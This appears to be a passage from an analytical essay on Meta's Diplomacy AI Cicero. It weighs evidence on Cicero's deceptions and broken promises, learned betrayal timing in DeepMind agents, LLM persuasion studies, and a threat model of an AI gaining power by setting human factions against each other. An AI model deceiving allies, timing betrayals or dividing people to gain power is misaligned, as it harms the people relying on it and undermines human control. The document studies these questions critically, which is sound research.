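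Goff's remark carries some weight because the team could see Cicero's plans while it played and its opponents could not. But the team also had an interest in Cicero being seen as honest. Meta AI promoted Cicero with a video titled "Using honesty as a tactic", and wrote on the same page that Diplomacy players can misrepresent their plans.

The paper is more cautious than some of these statements. Brown and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely" honest and admit that it occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans. *Vice* went further, reporting that Cicero "does not lie".

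Neither the paper nor its supplement reports what share of Cicero's messages were honest, but a test of the filter that compared messages with plans allows a rough estimate. The test used messages from an early version, and 7 of the roughly 760 messages the filter let through (0.9%) contradicted the plan. Cicero sent about 130 messages per league game, so at this rate roughly one message per game would have contradicted its plan.

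Some of those messages would have been confused without misleading anyone. But the estimate covers only contradictions about moves. It leaves out unannounced changes of plan, promises about later turns, and anything Cicero said about itself. Most of the cases that Park and colleagues found are of these kinds.

### The North Sea plot

The best-known case comes from a league game in which Cicero played France, with people playing Germany and England. The North Sea lies off England's east coast, and a fleet there can attack London or Edinburgh. Park and colleagues describe these events:

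1. Cicero discusses with Germany which of them should move into the North Sea, and they decide on an invasion.
2. Cicero tells England that it will defend England if anyone invades the North Sea.
3. England believes that France is protecting it there.
4. Cicero reports to Germany that they are ready to attack, and mentions that England thinks it has French support.

Cicero won the game with more than twice as many centers as the second-place player. Park and colleagues say that repeated deception helped it win. That is plausible, but one game can't show how Cicero would have done if it had dealt honestly with England.

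"AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions" defines deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. The definition does not require the deceiver to have beliefs or desires, because it is hard to say whether an AI system has any. The test is whether the system's behavior regularly leads people to false beliefs, and whether people would call the same behavior deceptive in a human.

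Cicero's treatment of England looks deceptive by that definition, whatever was happening inside the program. A person who made the same promise between two conversations with the attacker could not claim to have been honest. The definition also suits anyone mainly concerned with the victim, since England is equally badly off whether the promise was a lie or a plan that changed.

But Park and colleagues go further and call this "premeditated deception", saying that Cicero never intended to keep its promise. Their definition of deception can't support this, because it sets aside questions about what Cicero planned when it wrote to England.

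### Did Cicero plan to betray England?

Park and colleagues base the stronger claim on the order of events. Cicero planned the attack with Germany before it reached its understanding with England, so in their view it cannot simply have changed plans.

The order of events is awkward for Meta, but it doesn't settle whether Cicero was honest, because Cicero made a new plan after every message. It could have planned to attack with Germany, switched to defending England while talking to England, and switched back when it returned to Germany. Two reversals that end at exactly the original plan would not be a very convincing explanation from a person, but they are possible in a program that kept no commitment from one calculation to the next.

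Cicero may have been using more than one plan at a time. Each of its six conversations ran on its own machine, so the machine writing to England could have been using an older plan than the machine writing to Germany. In that case, Cicero would have told the two players incompatible things, each consistent with the plan its machine was using.

Cicero offered to defend England if someone invaded, but an intent contains only orders, so it cannot express that condition. Another possibility is that the language model produced a natural reassurance that did not correspond to any order.

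The last message to Germany seems to count most heavily against Cicero. It shows that Cicero had information about England's mistake and used it to reassure Germany, without correcting England. A person who tells an accomplice that the victim suspects nothing is in effect confessing to a plan, but the message is weaker evidence that Cicero planned the mistake. Its language model had access to all six of its conversations and was trained on messages from people who write such things to their accomplices, so it could describe the mistake accurately without any part of the program having planned it.

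The intent behind the promise to England would settle much of this:

| Intent when Cicero wrote to England | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Support the English fleet, or leave it alone | The promise matched the plan, which later changed |
| Attack the North Sea, or support Germany's attack | The promise was false when sent, and the filters missed it |
| No order that affects the North Sea | The promise had no plan behind it |

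Only an intent to attack would support the charge of premeditation, and even then the language model might have made the promise because it strayed from its instructions. Showing that Cicero planned the deception would require evidence in the logs that it chose the promise because of its effect on England. The filter for damaging messages calculated such effects, so its scores for the candidate messages would also be useful.

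Wongkamjan and colleagues logged Cicero's intents in their 24 games with people, but they captured only 2,632 intents for more than 20,000 messages. They used the intents to measure persuasion and did not check whether Cicero's promises matched its plans at the time.

Even if the logs showed that Cicero changed its mind, as Meta claims, that would mean only that its promise to England was honest when made. England was still relying on the promise after Cicero decided to attack. Someone who abandons a promise and knowingly lets the other person keep relying on it is deceiving them from then on. Cicero's design allowed it to stay silent, and its filter made it less likely to warn England.

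### A broken pact and a phone call

In the same game, Park and colleagues found that Cicero agreed with England on a demilitarized zone, an area that both players promise to keep their units out of, and soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another game, Cicero played Austria and had a non-aggression agreement with the person playing Russia, but attacked anyway. When Russia asked why, Cicero answered that it had expected Russia to take guaranteed gains in Turkey and then turn on Austria.

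The answer may be accurate, since Cicero's planner predicted what each neighbor would do, and a high predicted chance of a Russian attack could have made a first strike the best move. But Cicero's language model received only the planner's orders, not the reasons for them. Brown and colleagues list Cicero's explanations of its own actions among the things that intents could not control. The reply to Russia is therefore what a player might say after such an attack, and is poor evidence of why Cicero attacked.

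Both cases fit a silent change of plan better than a lie. Park and colleagues treat them as dishonest because they hold that an honest commitment must be sincere when made and then kept. The second condition is strict for Diplomacy. A player who told Russia a turn in advance that the pact was over would still fail it, although most people would find that fairly honorable. Russia got an explanation only after the attack, when it asked for one.

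Cicero also made a false statement that involved no plan. Its computers went down for ten minutes during a game, and when a player asked where it had been, it wrote that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues call this a bald-faced lie that may have increased the player's trust by making Cicero seem human.

The statement was false, and it concealed that Cicero was a machine. But the language model's input included the time since the last message and nothing about its computers failing, so the model could not have given the true reason. It produced the sort of excuse people give instead. The researchers regarded such inventions as errors and tried to filter them out. The statement is best described as causing a false belief without any intention to deceive, because "lie" implies that Cicero had the truth and hid it, and "error" alone leaves out the effect on the player.

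### What the examples leave open

Park and colleagues write that they found numerous examples of deception, but they don't say how many, or how many promises Cicero made or kept. They were looking for deception and published some of the most striking cases. Cicero sent 5,277 messages in the league, so it could have told dozens of lies and still have been honest in about 99% of its messages. The examples therefore show that Cicero sometimes misled its allies, but they don't rule out that it was largely honest. They also don't establish that it deceived people systematically, which the definition requires.

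Park told Courthouse News that he began investigating because Meta's sentence about honesty sounded "suspiciously rosy and overconfident". He reasoned that betraying allies at the right time is an advantage in Diplomacy, so a program that did so well was unlikely to have been honest. This was a good reason to check the records, but it is weak evidence of dishonesty by itself, because expert players say they rarely lie and Cicero's tactics can account for much of its success.

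The paper appeared in the journal *Patterns* on May 10, 2024. According to Live Science's *'Master of deception'*, Park said that Meta had "failed to train its AI to win honestly". In a reply to the news agency AFP, printed in the Taipei Times (2024), Meta called Cicero "purely a research project" and said it had trained the models only to play Diplomacy and had no plans to use the research in its products. The company did not contest the claim about deception or address whether its own description of Cicero as largely honest was right.

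Others doubted that the word "deception" applies to a board game. A commenter on *On the Diplomacy AI* compared Cicero to the computer opponents in the video game *Civilization*, which sometimes attack despite a peace treaty. The comparison is fair with regard to harm, since Diplomacy players accept the risk of betrayal by playing. It describes the program less well, because Cicero made its promises in ordinary English to people who thought it was human, and its builders had tried to make those promises honest.

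### How often did Cicero break its word?

The 24 games that Wongkamjan and colleagues organized provide a rate of broken commitments, which the league examples lack. Their software looked for messages in which a player committed to a move and compared them with the orders the player finally submitted. It counted any mismatch as a broken commitment, whether the player had lied, changed plans or made an honest mistake.

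| Sender | Recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero | People | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% |
| Cicero | Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% |
| People | Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| People | People | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

Cicero broke commitments in 0.76% of its messages to people, about half the 1.5% rate in people's messages to one another. These are percentages of all messages, including greetings and questions, so they don't mean that Cicero kept more than 99% of its promises. That share can't be calculated because nobody has published the number of promises.

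The choice of denominator matters because Cicero wrote almost twice as many messages as a human player. The difference nearly disappears when broken commitments are counted per player. The software found 130 across Cicero's 99 seats, or 1.3 per game, and 98 across the 69 human seats, or 1.4 per game. A person playing with Cicero could therefore expect about as many broken promises from it as from a human player.

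Only about half the cases the software flagged were genuine, and it missed 29% of the genuine ones. The absolute numbers are therefore uncertain, but the comparison between the two kinds of player still holds if the software was equally accurate for both.

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that humans are more deceptive than Cicero. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, said in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous". Park's team called Cicero an "expert liar" based on different evidence. They picked out conversations in which Cicero had misled someone effectively, while May's team counted broken commitments across many games. The two descriptions can both be true if Cicero seldom deceived but occasionally did it well.

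The conclusion that people are more deceptive than Cicero holds only for broken commitments about moves. Human players also marked 4.3% of their own messages as lies, but Cicero could not mark its messages, so there is no comparable figure for it.

### Why did people suspect Cicero more?

The human players suspected Cicero of lying about twice as often as they suspected one another, even though it broke fewer commitments per message than they did. They marked 14.4% of its messages to them as lies (1,005 in all), compared with 7.1% of the messages they received from one another. In a survey, they also rated humans as more transparent than Cicero.

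Both figures can be right, because suspicion was a very poor guide to lying. Of the 2,276 messages between people, the senders marked 45 as lies. The recipients suspected 162 messages, but only five of those were among the 45. Picking 162 messages at random would have caught about three.

There is no reason to think the players judged Cicero's messages much more accurately, so the 14.4% measures distrust. Several things could have raised it. The players knew that a program was taking part, and some may have suspected anyone who wrote like one. Cicero's mistakes could also have looked like lies, because other players would struggle to tell a confused program from a dishonest player.

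Its permitted forms of misleading would have added to the distrust. Suppose that Cicero chats with England about Norway, says nothing about the Channel and then attacks there. It has broken no commitment, and the software records nothing, but England may well look back on the friendly messages as lies. Cicero was also usually the stronger player, so people had many occasions to feel betrayed by it. (Players marked messages as they arrived, so an attack would mostly have affected how they judged the messages that came after it.)

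The software missed false offers of alliance and deals made over long exchanges, which could also explain part of the gap. But it would have to have missed a great deal, because players suspected 19 of Cicero's messages for every one in which the software found a broken commitment.

Keeping its word about moves did not earn Cicero a reputation for honesty among people who knew that a program was playing. For an AI that needs allies, this distrust may matter as much as the broken promises.

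### When other players punish broken agreements

Whether honesty helps a player in Diplomacy depends on how other players respond to dishonesty. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind studied this with AI players in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (2022). Their programs exchanged formal agreements for the next turn instead of messages in English. Each agreement was either a promise not to attack each other or a complete set of orders for both sides.

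Programs that could make agreements and always kept them won up to 2.5 times as often as identical programs that could not communicate, but they were easy to exploit. The researchers built a "deviator" that makes an agreement, assumes its partner will keep it, and then picks the orders that are best for itself. Deviators won two to three times as often as the programs that always kept their agreements.

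The researchers then gave the honest programs two ways of responding. Some refused to deal with a deviator for the rest of the game. Others punished it, by choosing the orders with the highest value of

own chance of winning − deviator's chance of winning

Refusing to negotiate reduced or reversed the deviators' advantage. Punishment worked even better, and when most players used it, deviators won less often than the players they had cheated. But punishing also hurts the player who does it, so programs that kept learning might gradually stop.

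In a last experiment, the researchers let a deviator learn when to break its agreements against six opponents that punished broken agreements. It learned to wait until the immediate gain was large and the others had little power left to retaliate. It kept 99.8% of its non-aggression agreements. In the games where it broke one, it waited until around turn 82 of 101 on average, and it won 53% of those games. Overall, it won only 1.7% more often than its opponents. The results were almost the same for agreements about complete sets of orders.

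These results weaken Park's argument that a successful player must have been dishonest. People hold grudges in Diplomacy, and against opponents who punish betrayal, a program does best by keeping nearly all its agreements. But the results also weaken any argument that a program is trustworthy because it rarely breaks commitments. The learned deviator was honest 99.8% of the time because that left it free to betray its partners when it mattered most. Wongkamjan and colleagues do not report when in the game Cicero broke its commitments or how much it gained by doing so. Those details would help to distinguish well-timed betrayals from routine changes of plan.

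Cicero chose its orders in a similar way to the simpler deviator. It picked its best response to what it expected its partners to do, and only the small bonus for consistency favored keeping its word. Unlike the learned deviator, it did not calculate whether a victim could retaliate for a broken promise. It mostly told the truth about its moves because it promised what it already planned to do. A promise from Cicero was therefore decent evidence of its plan at that moment, but much weaker evidence of what it would do if the next message made another plan look better.

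A partner could guard against this by looking at the board as well as the promise. *Should I Trust You?* does this by using Cicero's value model to judge requests. The human players did little better than chance at detecting insincerity in the wording, and this method does not depend on that ability.

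## Were Cicero's weaknesses as a negotiator due to its design?

Cicero was better at choosing moves than at negotiating. Wongkamjan and colleagues describe its messages as transactional, whereas top human players build alliances. In their games, Cicero's suggestions changed people's plans about half as often as suggestions from other people did. This was partly due to decisions Meta's researchers made in 2022, which a developer today would not have to repeat. But no one has yet shown that newer language models can persuade a human rival to make sacrifices to help them, so Cicero's design may not fully explain its weaknesses.

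### What Cicero's planner could not express

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero reasoned about conversation only through players' orders for the current turn. It had no model of how a message might affect a relationship over the rest of the game. Its intents also contained only orders, so the planner could not decide that it needed to know where an English fleet was going and have the language model ask. Nor could it decide to share information to win trust, or to explain an attack. Cicero did ask questions, but its language model wrote them because people in similar positions ask questions.

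The researchers considered richer intents that might have set a message's tone or made it about a third player's moves. They found that these would be harder to label in human messages, harder for the planner to choose, and more likely to push the language model beyond what it was trained on. These problems arose largely because Cicero's language model had to learn to follow intents from labeled examples. Current models follow instructions in plain English, so a developer can ask for a different style of negotiation by rewriting a prompt.

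Cicero's language model was also small, and contradictions that got past its filters could lead to more. The model tended to imitate its earlier messages, so one short or incoherent message made another more likely. A confused ally might also ask Cicero to explain a mistake, which was hard and could lead to another mistake. A larger model would probably have made fewer of these errors, but later systems differ from Cicero in too many other ways to show how much size alone would have helped.

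### Language models that play without special training

The harness in *Democratizing Diplomacy* uses a general-purpose language model both to negotiate and to choose moves, without a separate planner. It gives the model a text description of the board and a list of legal orders. After each round of messages, the model rates its relationship with every other player on a five-step scale from enemy to ally. It reads these ratings and a private diary on later turns, so it can take account of a relationship's history in a way that Cicero's planner could not.

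In the main test, one model played France against six copies of Devstral-Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters. Each tested model played 20 games, which had three rounds of messages per turn and could run no later than the game year 1925. The tested models were from 2025 and included OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi-K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot. A model's score was based on the year it survived to and its number of supply centers, plus a bonus for an early win.

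Larger models generally scored higher, and o3 and Kimi-K2 did best. But the game engine rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders as invalid. The results also depended heavily on the instructions. Devstral-Small won nine of ten games as France with prompts that urged it to attack, compared with three of ten before.

The o3 results suggest that valuing relationships can lower a player's score. Other players usually rate a player less favorably as its army grows, but they stayed on good terms with o3 even when it was large. The researchers suspected that these friendships kept o3 from taking its allies' territory, so they compared it with Kimi-K2 in games without dialogue, where o3 scored 3.1 points more. In games with messages, its lead was only 0.65 points, which could easily be chance. If the researchers are right, Cicero's disregard for long-term relationships may have hurt its diplomacy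 but helped it on the board.

To measure reliability, the researchers followed four models through eight games each, again as France. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o looked for promises in France's messages, sorted them into four types and kept the one it was most confident about. Another copy compared that promise with France's next orders, and counted a failure to act as a broken promise. These are the shares of promises that each model broke:

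| Model | Support for another player's unit | Joint attack | Defense or non-aggression | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 60% | 19% | 10% |
| Qwen3 | 74% | 62% | 34% | 25% |
| Mistral-Small | 76% | 78% | 29% | 23% |
| Kimi-K2 | 72% | 62% | 49% | 30% |

The average rate of broken promises ran from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2. The researchers call these betrayals and suggest that the models break the promises that would limit their freedom most. But errors could explain much of the pattern. A player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, while a promise of support requires a correct order that matches the ally's move, and these models often wrote faulty orders. Whatever the cause, failing to deliver promised support two times out of three makes a model a poor ally.

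The measurement is rough. In a check on 50 messages, three copies of GPT-4o acting as judges agreed 84% of the time, which shows that the judge is fairly consistent but not that it is right. The rates also cannot be compared with Cicero's 0.8%, because that figure is a share of all its messages rather than of its promises.

The same researchers also tested persuasion in a position where every other player regarded Turkey as an enemy. They told the model playing Turkey to improve these relationships by an assigned method, while copies of Mistral-Small played the other countries. Appeals to reason, empathy or fairness achieved almost nothing. Lies succeeded in 11% of attempts, and a fake administrator's command to obey succeeded in 31%.

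The results of *Democratizing Diplomacy* are a poor guide to how people would respond, because every player was a language model and a human would not take the fake command seriously. The games show that a general-purpose model can play full Diplomacy without Cicero's specialized components, but they provide no evidence that it could recruit a human.

Two other systems still use some specialized training. Richelieu (2024) improves through self-play, and *DipLLM* (2025) fine-tunes a language model to make strategic decisions. Both are attempts to play Diplomacy better, but Cicero's results suggest that a program can do that without becoming much more persuasive.

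### Can current models persuade real people?

AI looks much more persuasive in large experiments on political opinion than in Cicero's record. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a position before and after a conversation. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, the AI versions moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale.

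The models were most persuasive when instructed to supply facts and evidence. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. Instructions to use deep canvassing, a method that relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories, worked worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would move opinions by 15.9 points, but about 30% of its factual claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

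That study had no human persuaders, but *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested language models against people with strong incentives to persuade. The experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics, had paid time to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

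| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. Forty-three of the debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved slightly, to 9.7 points, but the AI still led by 4.1 points.

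An earlier review, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), seems to contradict this. It combined previous studies and found no significant overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans, with an average gap of 0.02 standard deviations. But results depended strongly on the model, the subject and whether there was a real conversation. The 2026 contest used newer models in live conversation, with instructions already known to work well, so it is the better guide to what a well-prepared AI can do now.

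The AI's advantage came mostly from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

In a game like Cicero's, an AI would lose much of the advantage it had over the debaters. A blitz player with five minutes to write to six other players has no time for 294-word messages, and all seven can already see the board. The AI would still gain from being able to answer everyone at once. The political experiments therefore don't show that a current model would be twice as persuasive as Cicero in the same league, or even as persuasive as a good human player.

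### Why a changed opinion is not yet an ally

An ally in Diplomacy gives up a unit's move, and perhaps leaves a border open, to help someone who may attack next year, while other players offer rival deals. A participant in a persuasion experiment hears only one side, uses a slider to report their opinion, and loses nothing if the argument was bad. Someone whose agreement rises from 40 to 53 on the scale may not be willing to act on it.

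AI can get people to act when the action takes little effort. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) report two experiments with 14,779 people in the United Kingdom. After talking to an AI for about seven minutes, participants could sign a real petition with their name and email address. Those who talked to a persuasive AI were more likely to sign than those who discussed a neutral topic with an AI, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Neither experiment compared the AI with human persuaders.

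The researchers also found no correlation, in either experiment, between how much a version of the AI changed opinions and how many signatures it produced. The instruction to provide information about the issue was among the best for changing opinions, but it produced the smallest increase in signatures of the eight strategies in the second experiment. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. An AI that is good at changing opinions may therefore be no better at gaining active supporters, and its easiest recruits are likely to be people who already want what it is asking for.

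The last experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues was a slightly stronger test because it involved money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6% of the bonus over the control group, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3%. This is a large difference in real behavior, but participants could lose at most £1, and the money went to a respected charity rather than a competitor.

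The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants from the opinion experiments again, a median of ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision to give. A real ally would hear from the AI again in the meantime, so these results show only how long the effects of a single conversation last.

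Repeated contact can make things worse for an AI that misleads people. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 1,242 people, participants took a ten-question quiz while a partner, either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to steer them toward one of two answers. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders for successful persuasion. The experiment randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer on each question.

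Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders, including answers they would have chosen anyway. Claude's advantage was largest when it argued for wrong answers, which quiz takers chose 45.7% of the time, compared with 35.4% for human persuaders. Claude's lead shrank from about 13 points on the first question to about four by the tenth, because its success rate fell by roughly one point per question while the human persuaders' rate stayed level.

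The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After a quiz taker had confidently rejected one of these arguments, compliance with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. The same experience with a human partner made almost no difference. This was an exploratory analysis, and the rules forced Claude to mislead people about half the time. An AI that could choose when to lie might keep its credibility for much longer, as the learned deviator in DeepMind's Diplomacy experiments did. Still, an AI that people catch misleading them seems to lose more trust than a person does, a handicap in a game that lasts many turns.

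### One person among three language models

Testing recruitment directly requires people and current models to play together in a game where helping someone means giving something up. Few experiments do this. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), for example, 216 people traded chips in groups of three, but the AI agents replayed the same games without them.

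The closest match is a game inspired by *Risk*. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) seated one person with three language models in each of 82 games. The 40 participants were students and faculty at the researchers' university. In each game, four players compete for 12 territories, and each has a secret goal of controlling two particular regions. Players can see only the territories they hold or border. Once per turn, a player may open a private negotiation of up to eight messages, but the resulting deals are not binding. Players can also sacrifice some of their own troops to strengthen an opponent's territory, a favor much like a support order.

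The researchers designed the game to need less calculation than Diplomacy, so that negotiation would matter more. This seems to have worked, since in games among AIs, agents won 22.2% of the time when they could negotiate normally and 12.3% when they could not negotiate at all.

The researchers then compared the human players with AI agents that started from the same 82 positions. The table's figures for the average agent cover six models, of which Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the strongest. Both AI columns come from games without people, so Gemini's win rate doesn't measure how well it plays against humans.

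| | People | Average AI agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 83.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises to send support, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |

(The paper's introduction gives 73.5% for the share of people's negotiations that ended in a deal, while its results give 83.5%.)

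With four players, an equal share of wins would be 25%. People won 41.5% of their games, which leaves their AI opponents an average of 19.5% each. The AIs had little trouble getting people to make deals, but most of the deals required little, such as agreements not to attack. People promised to send troops in about one in 16 deals, a sixth as often as the average AI agent. They also kept only about two thirds of their agreements. According to the abstract, people were significantly less reliable than the AIs, but the difference is statistically significant only when they are compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

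This is the best evidence that Cicero's difficulties were not entirely due to its design. The AI players here had none of Cicero's restrictions on what they could discuss, and some were leading models of early 2026, yet they rarely obtained promises of costly help from a human. But every game had only one human player, so there is no record of what people would have promised one another. The human players may have been wary of machines, or they may have understood that giving troops to a rival is usually a bad idea.

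The researchers had also not told these agents to concentrate on getting help. When they did so in a later set of games, the agents obtained promises of support about twice as often, and their win rate rose from 22.2% to 30.9%. Telling them to deceive when necessary raised it to 32.7%. Changing how Cicero negotiated in this way would have required new training data, but these agents needed only a few lines of instruction. However, all the opponents in the later games were language models, which accept offers more readily than people do, and the researchers have not reported whether the same instructions would work on humans.

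## What does Cicero imply about an AI setting human factions against each other?

An AI weaker than humanity as a whole might still gain power over it by keeping people divided. The argument has four steps:

1. Humans belong to groups whose interests conflict.
2. The AI can offer some of these groups a gain at the expense of others.
3. Those groups accept the offer and keep their side of the deal.
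4. The AI ends up ahead of everyone, including the groups that helped it.

Cicero's games are mainly evidence about the offers it makes and whether people accept them. They can't show that an AI would create conflict, because the rules of Diplomacy already put the players in conflict. Seven players compete for 34 centers, so Germany and England would have been rivals even if Cicero had never written to either. In one case that Park and colleagues describe, Cicero proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England, but Germany had to attack somebody. Finding out whether Cicero made people fight one another more would require comparing games with and without it.

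The North Sea plot is a small, real example of an AI making such offers and people accepting them. Germany got a partner for its attack, England relied on a promise of protection, and Cicero finished far ahead of both. Meta treats a related skill as a strength, captioning a video on its project page "CICERO uses relationships with other players to keep its ally, Adam, in check."

Meta AI also wrote that people often preferred working with Cicero to working with other humans. The support orders in the league don't confirm this. Human players matched their supports and moves with those of other countries about a third more often than Cicero did. People accepted Cicero as a partner, but there is little evidence that they sought it out.

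Whether Cicero ended up "ahead of everyone" depends on whether that means having more than any other player or more than all the others combined. An AI that wanted to rule over people who might unite against it would need the second. A player with 13 centers could be well ahead of a runner-up with 6 while the other players together held 21. Cicero reached the 18 centers needed for an outright victory in at most ten of its 40 games. The rules end the game at that point, so the winner never has to hold the centers it has taken.

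### The arithmetic of division

Suppose that all 34 centers support one unit each and that one power has 10 of the units. If everyone else unites against it, it is outnumbered 24 to 10. But if it wins over a neighbor with 8 units in a single agreement, the two of them outnumber the rest 18 to 16.

But only 10 of those 18 units belong to the leader. The table shows the alliance as it captures the positions of the other 16 units and splits the gains equally.

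| Captured so far | Leader | Ally | Others | Alliance against the others | Leader against everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 16 | 18 to 16 | 10 to 24 |
| 6 | 13 | 11 | 10 | 24 to 10 | 13 to 21 |
| 12 | 16 | 14 | 4 | 30 to 4 | 16 to 18 |
| 16 | 18 | 16 | 0 | 34 to 0 | 18 to 16 |

For most of the war, the ally can still change sides and leave the leader with the smaller force. Its last chance comes when the leader has 16 units and everyone else together has 18, before the leader and the ally divide the other players' last four.

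An ally that thinks ahead has good options. It can demand nine of the 16 captures instead of eight, which leaves both powers on 17. Or it can turn on the leader right away and join the other 16 units, making it 24 against 10. Those players would gladly promise it some of the leader's territory. If the other 16 units acted as one bloc, any two of the three blocs would outnumber the third, so the leader would have no better choice of partners with 10 units than the ally has with 8.

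The leader's best protection is that the other 16 units belong to several players, say four players with four units each. Before they can win over the ally, they have to agree on who gets what, in private conversations that the others can't check. Meanwhile, the leader can approach them separately. If it has an understanding with two of the four, it can lose its main ally and it and those two still have 18 units against 16, which can keep the ally in check.

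On the real board, 18 units against 16 may produce only a stalemate, because a Turkish army can't help in Belgium and equal forces hold each other in place.

An AI that starts out weak fares worse, because it could decide which human faction wins and still be far from ruling. If two human blocs have 16 units each and an AI has two, whichever bloc the AI joins has the majority. But if the winners share the 16 captured units in proportion to their strength, the AI gets only about two of them. It ends with roughly 4 units, while its partner has 30.

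To overtake a stronger human partner, such an AI would need far more than its share of each deal, or a way to grow that its partner could not see or stop. In Diplomacy, every unit is visible on the board, and players can grow only by taking territory. Cicero's results therefore have no bearing on the claim that a weaker partner could overtake a stronger one.

### What the format gave Cicero

Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *On the Diplomacy AI* that Cicero was heavily optimized for exactly the setting in which it succeeded. He granted that the achievement was impressive but thought several features of the league had protected Cicero from its weaknesses.

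His most important point is that Cicero took little revenge when betrayed, but its opponents thought it was human and had to allow for any reaction, from indifference to spending the rest of the game making sure the traitor lost.

A hypothetical example shows how knowing that a neighbor is a program could change a player's decision to attack. Suppose the attack would gain the player two centers, but a vengeful victim would later make the player lose five. If the player puts the chance of revenge at 50%, the expected loss is 2.5 centers, which is more than the gain, so the player doesn't attack. If the player knows that the neighbor is a program that takes revenge only 10% of the time, the expected loss is half a center, so attacking is the better choice.

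Mowshowitz called the bots "free riders" for this reason. Other people's tempers protected them, but they spent no units on revenge themselves. In the game he analyzed, some bots threatened to hand their centers to a rival out of spite, but he judged this mostly talk. He concluded that "the Hard Problem of Diplomacy has not yet been touched", meaning the problem of how to respond to betrayal when others know what kind of player you are.

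This is a serious objection to treating the league as a model of takeover, because an AI that openly looked for allies could not rely on a human reputation. It would have to make its own threats believable, though that isn't impossible. Mowshowitz himself pointed out that much simpler programs in older strategy games had extreme retaliation built in, and DeepMind's Diplomacy programs made betrayal unprofitable by punishing it.

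Anonymity also let Cicero break its word to a player in one game and meet the same player in a later one with a clean record. Even within a game, Markus Zijlstra told Dharna and colleagues, Cicero's apologies for its silences worked well only if it didn't repeat them to the same player. An AI that needed the same government or company for years would quickly run out of excuses.

Mowshowitz saw another weakness in Cicero's honesty. Cicero usually told the truth about its current plan but was not bound by it, so a player who knew this could ask about the plan every turn and get advance warning. Few people have time to do this in a five-minute turn, and nobody in the league knew it would help.

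Mowshowitz's analysis holds up less well on silence. He listed among Cicero's advantages that it didn't give itself away by going silent toward its victims, but Zijlstra remembers that it did, and that it sometimes also fell silent toward an ally who had rejected its plan and suggested one that suited Cicero less. Silence can also set two players against each other when neither had planned to fight, as in Mowshowitz's own sample game. The human player, as Russia, had agreed with Austria to keep out of Galicia. When the Austrian bot didn't answer him one turn, he feared an attack and moved in, which probably started a war that nearly destroyed him.

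He also wrote that the league ranked players by finishing position, which rewards attacking the leader in ways that people find unnatural. The league actually used the sum-of-squares rule, which creates a similar incentive.

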